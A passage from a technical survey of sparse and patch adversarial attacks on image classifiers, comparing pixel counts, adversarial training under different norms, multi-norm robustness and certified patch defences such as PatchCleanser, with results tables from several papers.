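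Untargeted counts do not follow the prediction at all. The σ-zero median is five features on both datasets, and CIFAR-100 is easier to attack than CIFAR-10. An untargeted attack only has to make one wrong class score higher than the correct one, which may take a change to just one feature, however many classes there are. Real attacks can therefore succeed by changing fewer inputs than there are classes, but they may need to change more when pixel values are limited.

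### Adversarial training

Training against sparse attacks helps in practice, although Shamir and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should have no effect on whether adversarial examples exist, because the trained network is still piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran Sparse-RS on two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong and Liu had trained against sparse attacks. With 20 pixels changed, the networks still classified 35% and 61% of images correctly, while an ordinary network fails on almost every image with 10 pixels changed.

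Twenty pixels contain 60 features, over five times as many as the theory requires, and any wrong class counts as a success for Sparse-RS. The results are still compatible with the theory because the attack keeps every pixel within its valid range. Suppose that changing a pixel by 0.5 is enough to change the network's answer, and that training then makes the network a tenth as sensitive to that pixel. The attacker would now have to change the pixel by 5, so the adversarial example would still exist mathematically but would no longer be a valid image.

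When pixels must stay within their legal range, the argument does not support the prediction that adversarial training has no effect, and the measured gains from such training contradict that prediction in practice. Shamir and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network. Running their algorithm on one and recording how far the pixels leave the legal range would test the explanation directly.

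### From sparse changes to the dimpled manifold

The paper also left open whether a similar argument could work for L2 distance. Daniely and Schacham, who credit it as their inspiration, studied networks with random weights in which each layer is much smaller than the one before. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs x, some adversarial example lies within a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and that following the gradient finds it. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) trace later proofs for broader families of random networks back to the same 2019 paper.

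*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) takes a different approach to L2 attacks. It starts from the idea that natural images lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In this model, the decision boundary moves close to the manifold early in training. It then develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

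An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving a short distance off the manifold, without approaching any real image of the other class. This would explain why a perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole doesn't look green or mushy. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few epochs and then levelled off, as the model predicts.

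To test whether attacks leave the manifold, they approximated it with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. They then divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

| Dataset | Features | Manifold dimensions | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for attacks | Distance needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
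|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The attacks run mostly off the manifold, but so does a random direction, because the manifold has so few dimensions. The attacks were slightly more perpendicular to the manifold than chance on CIFAR-10, but not on the other datasets. The last column adds little independent evidence, because for a nearly linear classifier it should be close to the ratio for attacks. These measurements are equally consistent with the dimpled manifold model and with a gradient that has no particular relationship to the manifold.

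Such a gradient could also arise more simply, because gradient descent does not correct a network's initial random weights in directions where the training data never vary. Melamed and colleagues cite a proof that adversarial perturbations exist for two-layer networks when the data lie on a flat subspace, and show that such networks are almost linear in the directions perpendicular to it.

Later papers differ on how much of the problem lies off the manifold. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) cites the 2021 observations to support its theory of off-manifold attacks. However, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for attacks that stay approximately on the manifold, so leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation. Both the 2022 paper and the 2021 experiments rely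 on approximations of the manifold because its true shape is unknown.

The dimpled manifold account is separate from the class-count argument. It considers two classes and L2 distance, and it does not cite the 2019 paper. In this account, adversarial training also has a real effect, because training on attacked images deepens the dimples and moves the boundary further away.

The short L2 distances in the 2021 experiments suggest another reason why so few pixels are enough. If the classifier is roughly linear and its gradient is spread evenly over n features, reaching a boundary at L2 distance r takes about r√n full-range feature changes. The average distance was about 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet, which gives 17 and 58 features. An uneven gradient would lower these numbers, while features that cannot move across their full range would raise them. In earlier tests on ordinary networks,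 the median number of features changed was five to eight on CIFAR-10 and five to 37 on ImageNet. The r√n estimate is crude, but it is closer to the untargeted ImageNet counts than the class-count prediction of 1,001, and it doesn't depend on the number of classes.

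## Does training against dense perturbations protect against sparse ones?

Training a CIFAR-10 classifier against dense attacks means a sparse attacker must change roughly three or four times as many pixels to fool it. Those pixels are still only 1% to 2% of the image, so changing 20 pixels defeats nearly all of this protection.

Zhong and Liu compared networks that other researchers had trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks with two of their own, sAT and sTRADES, which they trained against their sparse attack. sAT uses standard adversarial training, and sTRADES uses the TRADES loss. The table gives robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) with 20 pixels changed.

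| Training | Limit in training | Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 4 | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| L2 | 0.5 | 4 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| L1 | 12 | 2 | 76.2% and 80.7% | 16.8% and 16.9% |
| L0 (sAT) | 120 pixels | 1 | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| L0 (sTRADES) | 120 pixels | 1 | 89.8% | 61.7% |

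The table omits two networks trained against PGD0, which mainly learned to withstand that attack's search method. The L-infinity figures in the table are slightly too high. With the newer GRS attack, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured 3.1% to 5.0% on four L-infinity-trained convolutional networks and 8.5% on a transformer.

L1 training gives the most protection of the three dense types. Under attack, the L1-trained networks still correctly classify 21% to 22% of the images they normally get right, compared with 6% to 8% for the L-infinity-trained ones. Zhong and Liu point out that L1 attacks tend to be fairly sparse, so these networks have already trained on something similar. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which introduced the random-search attack of that name, also reports that an L1-trained network was less vulnerable, especially when the attack could change 24 features instead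 of 24 pixels. Changing 24 features produces a total change of at most 24, which is much closer to the L1 training limit than the 72 that 24 pixels allow.

L2 training is not consistently better than L-infinity training. Two of the training recipes were used with both. With one recipe, a ResNet-18 kept 6.7% accuracy after L-infinity training and 4.9% after L2 training. With the other, a wider network kept 5.9% after L-infinity training and 10.2% after L2 training. When sAA is combined with GRS, the two ResNet-18s are about equal, at 4.2% and 3.9%, but the wider L2-trained network still does better than its L-infinity-trained counterpart, at 6.2% compared with 2.6%.

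### Smaller budgets and larger images

A budget of 20 pixels hides much of the benefit of dense training, because it is already far more than an attacker needs against an ordinary network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tested smaller budgets on CIFAR-10. These are robust accuracies under sAA:

| Pixels changed | Ordinary | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
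| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% | 59.2% |
| 15 | – | 10.8% | 13.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | – | 6.3% | 4.7% | 35.2% |
| 30 | – | 0.7% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

When an attack can change five pixels, the L-infinity-trained network classifies 44% of images correctly and the ordinary one 6%. Lowering the L-infinity-trained network's robust accuracy to about 6% takes 20 pixels. Lowering robust accuracy to between 20% and 24% takes three pixels on the ordinary network and ten on the L-infinity-trained one.

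Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found a smaller gain with the SparseFool attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L-infinity training raised the median share of pixels the attack changed from 1.27% to 2.44% (from 13 pixels to 25), and the attack still succeeded on every image. This near doubling means that some protection carries over, although Modas concluded that the two kinds of robustness are somewhat "mutually exclusive". The true increase may be larger. SparseFool treats the decision boundary as flat, and adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, so the attack probably exceeds the minimum number of pixels by less on the adversarially trained network.

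Croce and Hein reported in 2019 that L-infinity training did not help against sparse attacks at all. In the same tests, however, L-infinity and L2 training gave some protection against a less visible attack that limits both the number of changed pixels and the change to each one, probably because smaller changes are closer to what those networks had trained on.

The size of the attack matters for other kinds of transfer too. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types, none L0, on networks trained for 100 ImageNet classes. It recommends testing each type over a carefully chosen range of sizes. It also found that robustness from training against elastic distortions, which warp the image, transferred poorly to other attacks, and that this training sometimes made networks more vulnerable to them.

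On full ImageNet, L-infinity training makes little difference to the robustness of ResNet-50s at 20 pixels. Under GRS, the ordinary ResNet-50 has 17.2% robust accuracy, while two L-infinity-trained ones have 20.3% and 16.9%. The gap is clearer at 100 pixels, where the ordinary network falls to 0.9% and the other two fall to 3.0% and 3.4%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so these comparisons understate how well the L-infinity-trained networks resist attacks on images they classify correctly.

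The L-infinity-trained transformer XCiT does much better, with 44.6% at 20 pixels and 14.5% at 100. The same type of transformer was also the most robust of the five L-infinity-trained networks on CIFAR-10, though by only a few percentage points. The protection therefore varies widely between networks. Architecture probably explains some of this variation, but the networks also differ in training recipe.

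### What each kind of training rewards

A linear classifier shows why L-infinity training might offer so little protection against sparse attacks. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, dense attacks with a limit of ε reduce the margin as follows:

L-infinity: margin − ε × (sum of |w_i|)

L2: margin − ε × √(sum of w_i²)

L1: margin − ε × (largest |w_i|)

Training against an attack favours classifiers that keep the subtracted term small. Suppose ten features help distinguish two classes. In a typical image of one class, the first feature has a value of 0.5 and the other nine have values of 0.4. Each kind of training favours a different linear classifier among those that give this image a score of 1.

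| Training | Favoured weights | Drop when every feature changes by 0.1 | Features to change by 1 to flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 on the first feature, 0 on the rest | 0.20 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.30 on the first, 0.24 on the rest | 0.24 | 4 |
| L1 | 0.24 on every feature | 0.24 | 5 |

L-infinity training puts all the weight on the most informative feature, because that achieves the required score with the smallest total weight. The resulting classifier resists dense changes best, but an attacker can defeat it by changing one feature. L1 training spreads the weight evenly. A penalty on the largest weight has a similar effect, and it made Demontis and colleagues' spam filter more resistant to sparse attacks.

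This example matches the strong results of L1-trained networks, but it underestimates the benefit of L-infinity training, which helps real networks a little. L-infinity training can also reduce a network's total sensitivity. To first order, the damage from a sparse attack is that total multiplied by the attacked inputs' share of it. If training cuts the total to a tenth and triples the share, the damage falls by 70%. Weak protection could therefore be the net result of a lower total and a larger share.

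### Sparse gradients in trained networks

Under the linear account, L-infinity training should concentrate a neural network's gradient on fewer inputs. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

The theorem applies to a close variant of adversarial training, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how far an attacker can move the score in the wrong direction. For a small L-infinity limit ε, that distance is approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. As the number of training examples and hidden units grows without bound, and ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and a measure of complexity. Penalties on sums of absolute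 values tend to push small entries to zero, which would explain sparse gradients.

The proof covers only shallow networks and vanishingly small attacks, so Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients in deeper networks. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several L-infinity limits, using five random seeds, and examined existing ImageNet ResNet-50s trained similarly. Networks trained with larger limits had smaller gradients, with more entries close to zero.

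Shrinking every entry of a gradient equally also brings more entries close to zero, so an increase in near-zero entries does not on its own show that the gradient has become concentrated. The Hoyer measure does not depend on the gradient's overall size. It is 0 when all entries are equal in size and 1 when only one is nonzero. It also rose with the L-infinity limit, but not with L2 training or stronger weight penalties. This is good evidence that L-infinity training in particular concentrates gradients.

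*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offers some evidence on the separate question of whether concentrated gradients make networks more vulnerable to sparse attacks. Partway through its attacks, it measured the kurtosis of the pixels' predicted effects, which is high when a few pixels have far larger predicted effects than the rest.

| Networks | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 20 |
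| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 19 to 31 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 11 to 14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 55 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained convolutional networks | 250 to 410 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained XCiT | 128 |

Some of these figures fit the account well. On ImageNet, L-infinity-trained networks have much more concentrated gradients than ordinary ones, and XCiT, the most robust of the L-infinity-trained networks, has the least concentrated gradients in that group. But on CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained networks differ little from the ordinary one in this respect.

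More importantly, the earlier measurements showed that gradients don't reliably predict the effect of a full pixel change. A network can have very large gradients at a few pixels without being easy to fool by changing them. Sparse gradients are therefore a plausible explanation for why L-infinity training protects so weakly against sparse attacks, but nobody has yet shown that they are the cause. An experiment could test this by training networks with the same total sensitivity, concentrated to different degrees, and then attacking each one with changes to the same number of pixels.

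### When adversarial training makes attacks less sparse

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They found that after adversarial training, successful attacks had to change a larger share of the image, in some cases nearly all of it, and concluded that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

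They tested nine convolutional and transformer networks on four datasets. Their attacks limited the Lp norm, which generalises L1 and L2 distance by raising each change to the power p before adding:

Lp size = (sum of |change|^p)^(1/p)

They used values of p from 1 to 2. During adversarial training, three quarters of the images in each batch were attacked, each with a random p from the same range. For every network and every p, they then chose an attack size that cut accuracy to a third of its normal level and measured how sparse the resulting perturbations were.

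This training did not include L-infinity attacks. Values of p near 1 encourage a network to spread its weight over many inputs, so the result fits both the linear account and the relatively strong performance of L1-trained networks under sAA. L-infinity training seems to have the opposite effect. Shirian and colleagues tested two L-infinity-trained transformers and found that the strongest L1 attack became noticeably less successful when they forced it to spread out its changes.

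Duhme and colleagues made each attack large enough to bring the network's accuracy down to a third, which also explains part of their result. A more robust network requires a larger attack. Because no feature can change by more than 1, an L1 attack with a total change of 4 can fit into four features, but one with a total of 40 must alter at least 40. Perturbations can therefore become less sparse simply because they are larger.

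None of these attacks tried to minimise the number of changed pixels, either. An L1 attack may change most of an image when a dedicated L0 attack could cause a misclassification by changing ten pixels. The choice of algorithm also affected sparsity. Duhme and colleagues used one algorithm at p = 1 and another for larger values, and sparsity changed sharply between p = 1 and p = 1.01. On average, their two main measures of sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, although researchers usually associate L1 with the sparsest solutions. The study is good evidence that training changes the shape of Lp attacks, but it doesn't show how many pixels an attacker needs to change.

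### Training against sparse attacks

Training directly against sparse attacks works much better than relying on dense training, and it also works on larger images. On ImageNet-100, with 200 pixels changed, Zhong and Liu measured 61.2% robust accuracy for a network trained with sAT and 0.0% for an ordinary one. On traffic signs, with 600 pixels changed, they measured 85.4% and 0.3%. The sAT network was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on unaltered signs, at 99.8% compared with 99.9%, and more accurate on unaltered ImageNet-100 images, at 86.2% compared with 83.0%.

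*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels from 61.7% to 65.5%, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 82.2%. It also made training much faster. Training against a one-step sparse attack normally fails, as described earlier, so the paper smooths the training loss in two ways:

- Soft labels ask the network to match a set of class probabilities instead of giving one class a probability of 100%.
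- A mixed loss combines the errors on unaltered and attacked images.

Without these changes, one-step training had 0.0% robust accuracy. The mixed loss alone raised it to 2.6%, and soft labels alone raised it to 29.3%. Using both and adding random noise to the training images raised it to 63.0%. Training took 50 minutes, compared with about five and a half hours for the 20-step version. The accuracy figures come from sAA and may be slightly too high, since GRS lowered the robust accuracy of the original sTRADES network from 61.3% to 58.0% on the same images.

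There is little evidence on whether training against L0 attacks protects against L-infinity attacks. Zhong and Liu compared their L0-trained networks mainly under sparse attacks, which changed either scattered pixels or groups of pixels such as rows and patches.

Robustness to sparse attacks should protect a linear classifier well against dense ones if the sparse attacks can change enough pixels. The 120 most heavily weighted pixels of a CIFAR-10 image hold at least 11.7% of the total weight. On a mid-grey image, where each feature can move by half its range, changing these pixels can shift the score by at least 5.9% of the total weight. A dense attack with a limit of 8/255 can shift it by only 3.1%. A linear classifier that withstands every 120-pixel change to such an image therefore also withstands the dense attack. This is not guaranteed with 20 pixels, because the largest sparse shift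 could be as small as 1.0%.

Real networks may not behave this way. Training against 120-pixel attacks does not make a network robust to them, and sAT's robust accuracy falls to 19.5% at only 30 pixels. A network might also learn to discard extreme values, as the truncated sums described earlier do, which would give little protection against small changes to every pixel. Running a standard L-infinity attack on sAT and sTRADES would be a simple test.

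### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple statistical setting, no classifier can be fully robust to both sparse and dense attacks. The conflict arises when the data contain a few strongly predictive features that a sparse attacker can change and many weakly predictive ones that a dense attacker can change.

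Suppose one strong feature is always +1 in class A and −1 in class B. Another 3,072 weak features average +0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B, each with independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. On unaltered inputs, the strong feature alone always identifies the class, and the sign of the weak features' average does so about 99.7% of the time.

Now consider two attacks:

1. A dense attacker takes an input from class A and lowers every weak feature by 0.1. The weak features now average −0.05, as in class B, while the strong feature stays at +1.
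2. A sparse attacker takes an input from class B and changes the strong feature from −1 to +1. The weak features still average −0.05.

The two kinds of attacked input have the same distribution but belong to different classes. If a classifier assigns 80% of such inputs to class A, it gets 80% of the class A inputs right but only 20% of the others. Any other split also averages 50%, so the attacker can always force an error rate of at least 50% when the classes are equally common. A classifier can easily resist either attack alone, by using only the strong feature against the dense attack or averaging the weak features against the sparse one.

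The conflict arises only when there are too few strong features. With five, a majority vote among them would resist both the small dense changes and any sparse change to two of them. Real images often contain several reliable clues to their class, so the theorem does not show that sparse and dense robustness must conflict in photographs. Showing that would require knowing how many such clues images contain relative to the attacker's budget.

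Tramèr and Boneh also found trade-offs in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together gave only 50% robust accuracy on MNIST. They attribute part of this low accuracy to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient misleading to attacks without making the network robust. Attacks that mixed two types of perturbation, using part of each budget, lowered accuracy further.

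### Training for several norms at once

Researchers usually judge training for several norms by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in the set. Union accuracy cannot exceed the network's accuracy under the most damaging attack.

Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the attack for each training step. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines several norms in one attack, which tries a move suited to each norm at every step and keeps the one that increases the loss most. The paper also notes that Tramèr and Boneh's robust accuracies might fall if their attacks restarted from several random points, so the results are hard to compare exactly.

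Combining norms at every step is slow. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) instead starts with a network that is already robust to one norm and usually trains it for only three more passes through the data. Its method trains against just the two extreme norms, L1 and L-infinity. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also keeps computation low, by picking one norm at random for each batch of images.

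*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to an earlier multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh, and reports the best union accuracy to date for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at two settings. Both settings have an L1 limit of 12. The first has limits of 2/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and the second has limits of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1.5 for L2.

Some papers use "union" to mean something weaker. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of the robust accuracies under L-infinity and L2 attacks. If half of the images survived only the first attack and the other half only the second, this average would be 50%, although no image survived both.

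Combining attacks remains difficult. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that robust accuracy fell when its attacks covered L1, L2 and L-infinity together, although more training data and clearer signals still helped. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. The net effect was a small loss. Training against Lp attacks usually helped against attacks that alter an image's meaningful properties, but training against the latter tended to reduce Lp robustness.

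These methods mostly combine L1, L2 and L-infinity and leave out L0. A linear classifier shows why this matters. Suppose that it withstands L1 changes of up to 12 and L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The squared Euclidean length of its weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of all the weights, in absolute value. It must therefore also withstand L2 changes of up to

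√(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

This is more than the usual L2 limit of 0.5, so training against L1 and L-infinity perturbations also covers L2 ones. It protects much less against sparse changes. The L1 limit covers full-range changes to 12 features, or four whole pixels, and adding the L-infinity limit does not extend that guarantee to the 20 pixels used in sparse tests.

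## Are a small patch and scattered pixels the same threat?

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image, usually a square, that the attacker can fill with any colours. It is a very restricted kind of sparse perturbation. On ordinary convolutional networks, a patch needs roughly ten times as many pixels as a scattered attack to fool the same share of images. But patches also defeat some networks that had seemed robust to scattered pixels, so tests with scattered pixels had overstated those networks' robustness.

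### Every patch is a set of pixels

A 5×5 patch changes at most 25 pixels, so a classifier that withstands every change to up to 25 pixels also withstands every 5×5 patch. In general, robustness to r² changed pixels implies robustness to any r×r patch. The reverse is false, because a classifier could resist every 5×5 patch and still fail when two pixels in opposite corners change.

Scattered pixels give an attacker far more options than a patch does. On a 32×32 image, a 5×5 patch can go in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, but there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 of the 1,024 pixels.

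A defender can go through all 784 placements of the patch. Trying every possible pixel pattern at each placement is impossible, but it is also unnecessary, because a mask over the patch hides whatever pattern it contains. A 9×9 mask hides a 5×5 patch in any of 25 positions, so 36 masks are enough to cover all 784 placements.

The defender doesn't know which mask has hidden the patch, so a defence called PatchCleanser also tries masks in pairs. When the singly masked copies of an image get different labels, it looks for a copy whose label stays the same whatever second mask is added. A wrong label caused by the patch fails this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The guarantee holds for any image that the network classifies correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. With 36 masks, checking an image takes 666 runs of the network, one for each mask alone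 and one for each of the 630 pairs.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports the same number of runs for patches covering 2.4% of a traffic sign image, the share that 5×5 pixels take up here. PatchCleanser guaranteed the correct answer for only 1.7% and 4.8% of images on two normally trained networks, because masks alone often made the networks misclassify images. Training the networks to handle masks raised these shares to 53.5% and 60.0%.

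A defender can't use this shortcut against scattered pixels. Even if each mask hid half of the image, it would take at least 45 million masks to hide every possible set of 25 pixels.

The contrast is just as sharp on larger images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences against a 32×32 patch, which covers 1,024 pixels or 2% of an ImageNet photograph. With a vision transformer, the defences guaranteed that a harmful patch would trigger a warning for 45.5% to 70.1% of images, depending on the method. This is weaker than guaranteeing the correct label. Against 1,024 scattered pixels, the randomized ablation method described earlier could guarantee nothing unless each of its partial views showed at most 33 of the image's 50,176 pixels.

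### Counting patches instead of pixels

Zhong and Liu treat both threats in one framework by counting groups of pixels. They list the allowed groups, such as every 3×3 square or every row. The group L0 distance between two images is the smallest number of groups needed to cover all the changed pixels. If the groups are 3×3 squares, nine changed pixels that form one square have a group L0 distance of 1, while nine pixels far apart have a distance of 9. If every group is a single pixel, the measure is ordinary L0 distance.

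The structured version of Sparse-PGD scores each placement of a chosen pattern instead of each pixel, so a 3×3 square on a 32×32 image has 900 scores. It selects the best placements and adjusts the colours of the pixels the pattern covers there. To update a placement's score, it adds up the gradients at all the pixels the pattern would cover. Switching from squares to rows, stars or letters only requires a different pattern.

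Because patches can overlap, the smallest number needed to cover a perturbation is hard to compute. The attack instead limits the number of patches it selects. In a simulation with fewer than five 3×3 patches, that smallest number was on average more than 95% of the number selected, so the attacker loses little by using the approximation.

The table shows robust accuracy under the structured version of Sparse-AutoAttack, except in the first row, which uses only one of its gradient attacks. Zhong and Liu trained the networks in the fourth column against scattered pixels, using sTRADES for CIFAR-10 and sAT for ImageNet-100.

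| Change allowed | Most pixels changed | Ordinary network | Trained against scattered pixels | Trained against the same shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |

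Training against scattered pixels gives some protection against other shapes, but the amount varies widely. It helps a great deal against a row and hardly at all against two 10×10 patches on ImageNet-100. Training against the shape used in the attack always works better. These experiments did not test patch-trained networks against scattered pixels.

### Patches expose a gap in the L0 tests

The fourth column also conflicts with results from scattered attacks on the same networks. sTRADES appeared to have a robust accuracy of 61.7% under attacks on 20 scattered pixels. Two 3×3 patches change at most 18 pixels, yet they lower its accuracy to 46.7%, so its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%.

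The discrepancy is much larger on ImageNet-100. The sAT network kept 61.2% accuracy when Sparse-AutoAttack could change 200 scattered pixels, but only 10.0% against two 10×10 patches. A single 14×14 patch (196 pixels) reduced accuracy to 14.6%. Most of this network's apparent robustness to 200 changed pixels came from the scattered search failing to find attacks that exist.

A likely reason is that these searches choose pixels individually, and compact blocks are a tiny fraction of the possible sets of pixels. If the first few pixels of a block do little damage alone, a search that keeps only improvements will never build the rest. Training may also have made the networks give less weight to a pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours, much as a median filter does. That would stop isolated changes, but not a block in which most of the neighbours have changed too. Zhong and Liu did not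 test either explanation.

Even without knowing the cause, evaluators can add patches to tests of L0 robustness, because there are few placements to search. GRS, which also chooses pixels individually, does not eliminate the gap. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, GRS and Sparse-AutoAttack together, with 20 pixels, still left the sTRADES network about ten points more accurate than the two patches did.

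### How many more pixels a patch needs

On ordinary networks, scattered pixels are a much stronger attack than a small patch. *Sparse-RS* tested scattered pixels, square patches and frames (thin borders around the image) on the same two ImageNet networks. The table shows the success rates, with each patch's position chosen separately for each image.

| Goal | Attack | Pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
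|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | Scattered, black-box | 50 | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| Any wrong class | 20×20 patch, black-box | 400 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Any wrong class | 20×20 patch, white-box | 400 | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Any wrong class | Frame 2 pixels wide, black-box | 1,776 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Random target | Scattered, black-box | 150 | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| Random target | 40×40 patch, black-box | 1,600 | 72.7% | 55.6% |
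| Random target | 40×40 patch, white-box | 1,600 | 99.4% | 94.8% |

When the attack must produce a randomly chosen class, a white-box patch of 1,600 pixels does about as well as 150 scattered pixels, so the patch needs about 11 times as many. When any wrong class will do, the patch needs about 8 times as many pixels on VGG-16 and more than 8 times as many on ResNet-50, where a 400-pixel patch still does much worse than the scattered attack. These ratios are rough because the study tried only one patch size for each goal and the white-box patches had the advantage of gradients. On ResNet-50, a black-box frame needs about 36 times as many pixels as the scattered attack, probably because the frame cannot move to a more useful part of the image.

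Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, compared scattered pixels with squares, rows, columns and diagonals of the same pixel count (4, 9 or 16). They used a black-box evolutionary attack on four vision-language models and two ordinary image classifiers. Scattered pixels did best on most of the models. On CLIP, which matches images to captions, a targeted attack with four scattered pixels succeeded about half the time, and a square needed 16 pixels to do as well.

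ALIGN, another vision-language model, was the clear exception. A 4×4 square flipped 99% of its predictions, and trying 30,000 random squares per image flipped about 85%. Botocan and colleagues suspect that the 3×3 filters in ALIGN's convolutional image encoder are responsible, because targeted success rose steeply when the square grew from 2×2 to 3×3. But ResNet-50 also uses 3×3 filters, and scattered pixels were the strongest attack on it, so filter size cannot be the whole explanation. The tests used only 100 images per model, which is enough to establish ALIGN's weakness but too few to establish small differences between shapes.

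### Transformers and whole squares

Many vision transformers cut an image into squares and process each square as one unit, called a token. A patch that fills a square gives the attacker complete control of that token. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters on ImageNet with DeiT-S, a transformer that cuts each image into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels, and a ResNet-50 of similar size. The tests kept the number of changed pixels fixed and varied whether the pixels had to stay inside one square. The figures are robust accuracies.

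| Pixels changed | ResNet-50, one square | ResNet-50, anywhere | DeiT-S, one square | DeiT-S, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 69.0% | 68.4% |
| 50 | 49.0% | 24.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| 151 | 30.7% | 0.8% | 26.8% | 14.0% |
| 251 | 24.0% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 3.6% |

Against ResNet-50, an attack needs 251 pixels inside one square to do as much damage as 50 pixels anywhere, about five times as many. Against DeiT-S, a transformer, it needs only about 1.3 times as many, so confining the pixels to a square weakens the attack much less. These ratios also depend on how well each attack's search works. With 25 pixels on ResNet-50, for example, an attack restricted to 32 squares cut accuracy to 38.5%, while the unrestricted attack cut it only to 49.2%. The unrestricted attack could have made the same changes, so its search missed better options.

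Whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks therefore depends on the attack. DeiT-S withstands a few changed pixels better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 withstands a fully altered square better. The result also depends on how large the changes can be. When Fu and colleagues let the attack alter one whole square but capped each change at 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. Without the cap, DeiT-S kept 6.3% and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%.

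Part of the transformer's weakness comes from attention, which lets each token draw information from the others. The attack on DeiT-S picks the square that receives the most attention at the fifth layer, then adjusts its colours to increase that attention. Choosing a square at random works nearly as well, leaving 7.4% accuracy instead of 6.3%. The experiments aligned each patch with the transformer's grid, but a sticker of the same size in a real scene would usually cover parts of four squares.

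A patch can also be both compact and faint. Zhong and Liu capped the colour changes inside two shapes on an ordinary ImageNet-100 network. With a cap of 8/255, a standard limit for dense attacks, a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels (3.5% of the image) lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 2.0%, while a circle of 208 pixels lowered it only to 44.2%. Raising the circle's cap to 64/255 lowered accuracy to 8.8%, so the smaller region needed larger changes to be effective.

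### Differences that have nothing to do with shape

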